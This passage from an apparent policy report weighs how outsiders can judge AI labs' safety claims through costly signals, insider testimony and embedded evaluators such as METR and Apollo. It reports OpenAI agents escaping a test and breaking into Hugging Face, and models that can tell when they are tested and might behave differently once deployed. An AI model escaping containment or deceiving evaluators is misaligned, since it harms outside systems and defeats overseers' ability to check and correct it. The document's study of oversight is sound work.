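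One of the three case studies, on private companies and large language models, compares the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 to Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. The report treats the card as the less successful signal. It credits Anthropic with a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, and counts the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost.

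Lost revenue isn't enough to meet Spence's condition. One would also have to know whether a strategic lab in Anthropic's place would have expected to lose more by waiting than it gained in reputation. The relevant loss is the one Anthropic expected in 2022, before ChatGPT showed how popular a chatbot could be, and it may have been much smaller than the loss appeared a year later. The report was more convincing when it compared acts with statements. A system card takes some work and may embarrass its publisher, but a strategic lab could publish one too and lose far less than it would from a long delay.

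According to a New York Times account relayed by The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023), Sam Altman rebuked Toner over the paper and told colleagues by email that it was dangerous to OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was scrutinising the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

The New Yorker then reported, citing an unnamed source, that Altman had spoken to directors one by one about replacing her. According to The Decoder's summary, the directors compared notes and found that he had wrongly portrayed some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative.

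The board dismissed Altman a few weeks after the paper came out, but that doesn't mean the paper was the reason. According to the New Yorker, the directors lost trust in him over how he had tried to remove Toner. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial, former directors again criticised Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*.

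The quarrel also suggests that OpenAI's chief executive placed a high value on a reputation for safety, since a few pages in a think-tank report alarmed him enough to confront a director. He may have been worried mainly about the regulator, but a regulator's good opinion is one benefit of being trusted. If being believed is worth that much to labs, they have a strong incentive to copy signals that are easy to send, and sincere labs need costlier signals to stand out.

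### Rich labs and poor labs

Rich labs can easily afford some costly signals. A $20 million gift is about four hours' revenue for a lab that takes in $40 billion a year. Outsiders could partly correct for this by comparing the cost with the size of the lab. They could also look for signals that require a larger sacrifice as a lab grows. A month without a new flagship model costs a large company far more in sales than a small one, and the founders of a valuable company give up more when they hand voting control to independent trustees. But a large lab may also gain more from being believed, so even a sacrifice in proportion to its size may not be enough to show that it is sincere.

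Poor labs have the opposite problem. A sincere lab with four months of cash left can't wait seven months, however much it cares about safety. In the first section's example, 40 of the 100 sincere labs didn't perform the demanding act. If they couldn't afford it, an observer who trusted them less for failing to act would misjudge all 40, despite reasoning correctly.

Tied-hands signals suit poor labs better, because a lab needs no cash to give up control of a decision. It can give trustees a veto over releases before it has any revenue. Donors could also pay for the safety work that a sincere lab does during a delay, which would lower the lab's monthly costs and let it wait longer. They would have to limit their grants to work that a strategic lab wouldn't want, since a grant that replaced lost sales would make waiting cheaper for both kinds of lab.

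### Audiences who misread signals

A costly signal doesn't help a sincere lab if observers don't understand what the lab gave up to send it. In an earlier experiment by Quek, senders who were more determined to fight were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to back down when the sender had paid. People can also believe too easily. In the 2017 experiments, 54% of those who read that a threat had no sunk cost still found it credible.

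Costly signals can be harder to interpret when they come from companies. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A lab might see a three-month delay as a major sacrifice, while an official used to ten-year weapons programmes might barely notice it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats the meaning of a signal as emerging from how a community uses it. If so, AI companies and the people who watch them may need years of shared experience before they agree on what a delay means.

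A lab can help by announcing in advance how long it will wait, what it will do in that time, and how much it expects to lose. An outside accountant could check the estimated loss. What the delay would have cost a strategic lab in the same position matters more, but it is harder to determine because it doesn't appear in any real company's accounts. Outsiders have to estimate it from what less careful rivals earned in the same months.

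### Labs that only want to look safe

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a costly act may prove only that a lab badly wants to look safe. A lab that values its reputation highly enough will accept a year's delay whether or not it cares about safety. Outsiders can reply that this doesn't matter much if the act also changes what the lab will want to do later. Writing about states, Patell and Guest distinguish costs that only reveal information about the sender from costs that give any sender more to lose by breaking its word, whatever its motives. A gift to a university is a cost of the first kind. A deposit that the lab forfeits after a breach is of the second kind, because it gives even an insincere lab a reason to keep its word.

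They also discuss a stronger measure, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, in which the sender makes the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. For instance, a lab might give an outside body one of two digital keys that a model needs to run. That would stop a lab that had changed its mind as well as one that had lied from the start. But the guarantee covers only the models outsiders know about.

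The $500 million deposit also works only if the trustee can learn that the lab has broken a security promise, which means letting someone inspect the lab. And the deposit has to be larger than what the lab could gain by breaking the promise. It would stop a lab from breaking a promise to gain $100 million but not $5 billion, so the contract would have to let the trustee demand more money as the lab grew.

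## The case for trusting people who know the insiders

A lab sends costly signals to convince strangers. Its own staff may need less convincing, because they see some of what it does in private. Vouching is testimony to a lab's good faith from people who work there or know its leaders. If outsiders have good reason to trust such a person, that person's word may be their best evidence about a hidden condition.

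### What insiders can see

Insiders often know about a problem long before the public does. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats said that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Anyone who knew and believed those employees would have learned of a problem that OpenAI's published safety reports were unlikely to mention.

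Colleagues also have better evidence of character, because they regularly see it tested without warning, such as when a manager has to decide whether to pass on a worrying result the week before a launch. A chief executive who feigned concern for safety for strategic reasons would have to keep up the pretense for years in front of hundreds of people, some of whom took the job because of the safety promises.

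Insiders can also leave. One Anthropic employee published a list on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, of things that would make them quit. The list included the company abolishing its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, the company severely or wilfully violating its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the employee losing trust in the leaders' integrity. The employee promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Publishing the list makes it a little harder for the employee to stay after an obvious breach, since doing so would be embarrassing.

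### Two people who vouch

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving the grantmaker after almost seven years to help design Claude's character. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. He thought the company was good for the world on balance, though he was less confident of this than he would have liked. But he wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

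Carlsmith disclosed his ties. He had shown the essay to both employers' communications staff and had agreed to get Anthropic's approval for anything he published about his work there. In the comments, he said he would accept shares for now.

Carlsmith's endorsement is weaker than readers might infer from his taking the job, and he wrote the essay partly to prevent that inference. He hadn't started work when he wrote it, so he wasn't reporting conduct he had seen from the inside. He also thinks it can be right for a safety researcher to work at a company that does more harm than good, and if he leaves, he expects it will be to do more useful work elsewhere. Outsiders therefore couldn't learn much about Anthropic from whether he stays or leaves.

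Holden Karnofsky is much closer to the company's leaders. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. He joined the staff in January 2025 and works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Fortune (2025), so when he defended the policy's 2026 changes, he was defending something he had worked on. The people who know a lab's leaders best often have the most reason to judge them favourably. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced an earlier interview with Karnofsky, it said his marriage gave him "both conflicts of interest and a front-row seat".

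In another interview, Karnofsky said, speaking only for himself, that if he ran an AI company he would stop rather than help develop a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In an unclear case, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act, and he couldn't draw a line in advance. This is probably an honest account of how he thinks, but outsiders would struggle to use it later to show that anyone had crossed a line.

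### Shares, salaries and friends

Employees who vouch for a lab usually gain from its success. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Shares can matter even more. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $2.5 million by helping to bring about a long pause that halved the share price.

Another Anthropic employee replied that they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when they argued internally for commercially costly decisions. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders needn't take their word for it, but thought other pressures were stronger, including their colleagues, a secure high-status job and the appeal of having inside information.

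If so, giving up shares would remove only part of the bias. Giving them to charity may remove less than it seems to, because someone who plans to donate shares still has a reason to want a high price, so that the charities get more. One Anthropic employee has made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares, and Karnofsky has said that his wife made a non-binding pledge to donate 80% of hers.

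Insiders also know only part of what happens. A researcher who works on Claude's character may not know how well Anthropic protects its model weights or what its chief executive has told investors. Carlsmith wrote that he didn't know the details of the company's lobbying. When employees say they have seen no problems, outsiders need to know which parts of the company those employees could see.

### The missing doubters

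Suppose 100 safety-minded researchers consider joining a lab. If the lab is trustworthy, 70 judge it to be so and join. If it isn't, 30 still do. A journalist who interviews ten recruits will hear ten endorsements either way. The number who considered the lab and turned it down would be much more informative, but hardly anyone records it.

Staff who develop doubts tend to leave, which keeps the remaining staff close to unanimous. In the revolt that brought Sam Altman back in November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter against the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike appear not to have signed, and all four had left by May 2024. A second letter that month might have drawn a higher share of signatures simply because the doubters were gone.

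### Twenty witnesses who count as two

Colleagues also tend to be wrong together, because they hear the same speeches, read the same memos and talk mostly to one another. Treat each witness's opinion of a lab as the truth plus an error. Let r be the average correlation between two witnesses' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each witness's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it is spread), the error in the average opinion of n witnesses has variance:

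σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For independent witnesses this is just σ² ÷ n. So a group of n correlated witnesses is as informative as this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty employees at r = 0.5 therefore count as 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two.

| Correlation r | 5 witnesses | 20 witnesses | 100 witnesses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
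| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Employees who vouch for a lab count as at most 1 ÷ r independent witnesses, however many there are, where r is the correlation between any two employees' errors. At r = 0.5, adding 80 employees to the first 20 adds less than a tenth of an independent witness, while adding one equally well-informed former employee whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds one full witness.

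These values of r are illustrative, and the right value depends on the question. It is probably high when the question is whether the founders are sincere, and lower when it is whether a particular safety test took place.

Karnofsky and Carlsmith share a professional history, so their endorsements of Anthropic give an outsider less evidence than endorsements from two unconnected people would. Karnofsky co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, as Rob Wiblin notes, and Carlsmith worked there for years before both joined Anthropic. Their views still differ from the company's in places. Carlsmith, for example, thinks he is substantially more worried than its typical employee about AI turning against people.

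The formula also leaves out any bias that all the witnesses share. If everyone at a lab rates it two points too high out of ten, the average of 1,000 employees' ratings will still be two points too high.

### Private promises about the frontier

Some of the best-known testimony about Anthropic concerns a promise it reportedly made in private. In a post of November 2025, the critic reports that Anthropic's leaders told people they wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly left a conversation with Dario Amodei believing this was a commitment. The writer Gwern Branwen has said that he spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and got a similar impression, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones.

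Anthropic's public statements were weaker. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it had held back some research and the first Claude, but it didn't promise never to release the best model on the market. Carlsmith lists the dispute about pushing the frontier among the controversies around his new employer, but doesn't claim to have studied it in detail.

Moskovitz and Branwen described what they understood, which may differ from what Amodei said. He could have described a plan that they took for a promise. Two matching accounts are better evidence than one, but they don't show whether he misled them or later changed his mind.

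Even if Amodei made the promise explicitly, the public couldn't have enforced it. It had no published wording, so nobody could establish what would break it or when it would expire. People who don't know about a promise can't object when a lab breaks it. If the promise had been a contract, normally only the parties to it could have sued. Investors are also unlikely to hold the lab to this promise, because their shares may gain value if the lab breaks it. Someone who receives such an assurance could make it more useful by asking for it in writing, with permission to publish it.

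### When silence has a price

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed the OpenAI exit agreements that William Saunders later described, which threatened critics' vested shares and forbade departing staff from mentioning that the agreements existed. Until then, outsiders could easily have been reassured by how rarely former employees criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to their shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. According to Transformer, Kokotajlo had already given up equity so that he could criticise the company.

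Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. Carlsmith mentions its secret non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, the company acknowledged that it had included them in some severance deals. It said it was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Such agreements make silence much less informative. Suppose ten people leave a lab. If they are free to speak, each has a 30% chance of criticising it publicly if it is badly run and a 5% chance if it is well run. All ten would stay silent 3% of the time at the badly run lab and 60% of the time at the well-run one. An observer who was 50% confident that the lab was well run should be 95% confident after hearing no criticism. If an agreement cuts both chances of criticism to a tenth, the observer should be only 56% confident after the same silence. An observer who doesn't know about the agreement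 will still be 95% confident.

### What resignations reveal

People usually give up something by resigning, so a resignation over safety tends to be stronger evidence than a complaint from someone who stays. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its total computing power, and anyone with the company's allocation records could check whether it kept that promise. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He made a sacrifice to be able to speak, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but records can't show whether he was right about OpenAI.

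Counting departures is much less informative. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, but OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes later changes, including co-founder John Schulman's move to Anthropic. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped leading OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks to become an intern on a healthcare team, but he stayed at the company. To interpret such a list, outsiders need to know why each person left and how many people would leave a similar team in a normal year.

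A resignation may also reveal little about the lab the person left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR's report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shaken him days earlier. His resignation shows how alarmed an informed insider was about AI, but it is weak evidence of hidden misconduct at Anthropic.

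### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Security staff found that some of them had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

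| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR about the Hugging Face attack was his job | It hadn't approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
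| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't the problem |

All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

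Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public evidence. OpenAI hasn't published its findings. The researchers can't easily prove that they never leaked anything, and the deleted messages might have supported either side. Both accounts could be partly true, if the three broke rules that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken colleagues. The best test would be how the company treated other staff who did the same things. The House Democrats asked what the three had shared, why this justified firing them and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

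According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who discussed the firings believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. That record includes the firing of Aschenbrenner, who says the document he shared with outside researchers was harmless. Suspicion of OpenAI is reasonable given this history, but Aschenbrenner's case is disputed too.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. It didn't in the following weeks. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

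Whoever is right about the dismissals, OpenAI's staff now have more reason to keep quiet. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. Before his dismissal, he posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. That post was good evidence at the time that OpenAI tolerated dissent, but it is much weaker evidence now.

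### Testimony that carries weight

A statement is good evidence when the speaker would be much less likely to make it if it were false. This condition is more likely to hold when the speaker saw the events, describes them precisely enough to check, and has something to lose by speaking.

| Testimony | Specific? | Against the speaker's interest? | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees say their founders are sincere | No | No | Nobody directly |
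| Carlsmith says no company has an adequate plan for safe superintelligence | Partly | Somewhat, since this includes his employer | Experts, for published plans |
| Kokotajlo says he lost confidence in OpenAI | No | Yes, he gave up equity | Nobody directly |
| Leike says his team was short of computing power | Yes | Somewhat, since he risked his relations with OpenAI | Anyone with the allocation records |
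| Two OpenAI employees say the company isn't monitoring its newest models properly | Yes | Yes, they were criticising their employer | Anyone with the monitoring records |
| An Anthropic employee says the Trust can appoint most of the board | Yes | No | Anyone, from the company's certificate |

Outsiders can misjudge which statements are against a speaker's interest. An employee who warns that AI could cause human extinction may seem to risk the company's business, but many people suspect such warnings help sell powerful models. An admission that a team skipped a test last month is harder to explain as marketing.

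Mixed testimony can also be more credible than uniform praise. One LessWrong commenter called Anthropic the best-managed company trying to build AGI, relying partly on private knowledge of its executives. The commenter also argued that Anthropic had misled employees about its Responsible Scaling Policy and that its Trust seemed to use little real power. Someone who only wanted to help the company would probably not have added those criticisms.

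The speaker's motives matter much less once somebody can check the claim. The Anthropic employee who defended the Trust had an obvious interest in doing so, but pointed readers to the company's certificate of incorporation, so they didn't have to trust the employee. An insider making a claim about internal monitoring could similarly name the model, the dates and the records, so that someone with access could look them up.

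## The case for letting evaluators inside

When an employee points to a log or a test result, it helps outsiders only if someone they trust can inspect it. The argument for outside evaluators is that a few qualified people can inspect such records for everyone else. Companies already show their financial records to auditors in confidence, and shareholders rely on the auditors' opinions without seeing the records themselves. Brundage and colleagues think AI needs a similar arrangement, because labs have good reason to keep many safety details confidential and most of those details take an expert to interpret.

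### Four levels of assurance

Some audits deserve much more confidence than others, so Brundage and colleagues grade them by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
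| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company, as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the labs closest to the frontier |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Takes the least on trust | That the company hasn't seriously deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

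Checking most of the hidden conditions requires at least the second level. A test of one model can show how it responds to a request for help with a biological weapon, but not whether staff are using a stronger model with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a test of one part as if it covered the whole company. To avoid this, they want auditors to interview staff and to see the insides of models, the training process, governance records and how computing power is divided. An auditor with that access could have checked, on the public's behalf, Jan Leike's complaint about computing power.

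Auditors also need deeper access because some models can tell when somebody is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well during testing and differently once deployed. An evaluator who can examine the model's internal workings doesn't have to rely only on its answers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outsiders bring independence and fresh expertise, but says they can't replace a lab's own safety processes because internal teams know their systems so well. That is true, and for the same reason evaluators usually need those teams' help to find anything.

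### What the public still has to trust

Suppose a lab secretly fails a condition. An evaluator exposes it only by finding the problem and then publishing it:

chance that a failing lab gets a clean report = 1 − (chance of finding the problem × chance of publishing it)

Suppose also that labs that meet the condition always get a clean report, and that an observer starts out 50% confident in the lab. These numbers are illustrative:

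| Chance of finding the problem | Chance of publishing it | Failing lab gets a clean report | Confidence after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 91% | 52% |
| 80% | 30% | 76% | 57% |
| 30% | 90% | 73% | 58% |
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 78% |

An evaluation is of little use unless the evaluator has both deep access and the freedom to publish what it finds. The right to disclose a redaction helps even when the finding stays secret, because readers then know that the report is incomplete.

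Readers have to estimate both chances themselves, which requires knowing whether the evaluator is competent, whether the lab handed over everything relevant, and what the evaluator stood to lose by publishing bad news.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most ambitious attempt so far took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, because rapid acceleration could produce dangerous capabilities with little warning. It published its findings on 5 November.

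Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the list included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- historical data on computing power and on how efficiently Anthropic used it in training;
- headcount, and records that credited progress to particular staff;
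- the amount of code staff wrote and the cost of running AI agents over time;
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The two sides had agreed beforehand on a wide range of topics that excluded particularly sensitive matters. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

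The estimate depended on models that the public couldn't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also found a much older one, "Unreleased 2022". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times acceleration in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. He no longer thought this argument worked once he added the unreleased models.

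METR was confident that training compute didn't explain why progress had sped up, because the growth of Anthropic's training compute hadn't sped up. METR's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in the pace of progress. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

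Employees gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered them quickly and a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

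METR listed several ways it might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better than it should. But further automation could push the rate higher. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times as it got more detailed data. Its staff disagreed about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

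Some of METR's confidence also depends on Anthropic. METR worked most closely with two of the company's researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. They were probably the best people to ask, but METR had no obvious way to know about records that nobody gave it. Its assessment therefore couldn't offer the assurance against deception that Brundage and colleagues reserve for their top level.

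### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose what kind of access it had, whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

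Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR.

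The argument for redaction is serious, because if the missing pages show that one technique produced half the gain, a less careful lab might copy it within weeks. But a lab could use the same argument to hide almost anything about how it builds models. Some details are worth money without being dangerous, and readers can't tell how many redactions protected the public and how many protected the business.

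Someone else could tell by reading both the full and redacted versions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted one. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them, and he wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material. If Anthropic later releases Models 2 to 4 and identifies them, outsiders can also run public benchmarks on them and see whether the scores fit METR's account, which may help a little.

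Readers have some evidence that METR doesn't just endorse what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that a staff survey had too few participants and badly framed questions, and thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up research at the time.

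The November finding is weaker evidence of METR's independence. It alarmed people who worry about AI, but Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares, and investors may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast.

The May review also shows how narrow an outside check can be. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR assessed whether the argument was sound, but not whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report.

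### The September pledges and the October negotiations

In an essay dated 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman backed the idea. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express.

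Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

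Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such a clause can amount to a veto if the lab decides what is confidential.

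### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators, according to the broadcaster CNA. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.

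METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

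Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. It compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. METR's position is somewhat weaker than that of bank inspectors, because a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave.

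These terms are better for the public than those of the acceleration assessment, which began earlier and let Anthropic redact anything non-public. How much better depends on how narrow the new categories turn out to be. If "model architecture" covers every technique that makes research faster, METR's next report on acceleration could have the same gaps as the last. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as saying it will openly describe the scope, access and limits of its work.

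### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedding. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

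OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose the redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether the worst findings have been removed. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each had announced:

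- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will set its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.
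- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, is the fourth.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The work could easily make OpenAI's models safer, but the public learns less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

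Apollo's agreement has the most detailed publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports, including an account of the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

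Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it. If they don't, OpenAI can decline to attest, and Apollo can then say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. Insiders' testimony is most valuable where there are no records, and those are the cases where OpenAI controls whether Apollo can publish it, though OpenAI could reasonably say that one engineer might be mistaken. OpenAI's staff have also had reason to be careful since the October dismissals. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would at least let people speak without a manager in the room.

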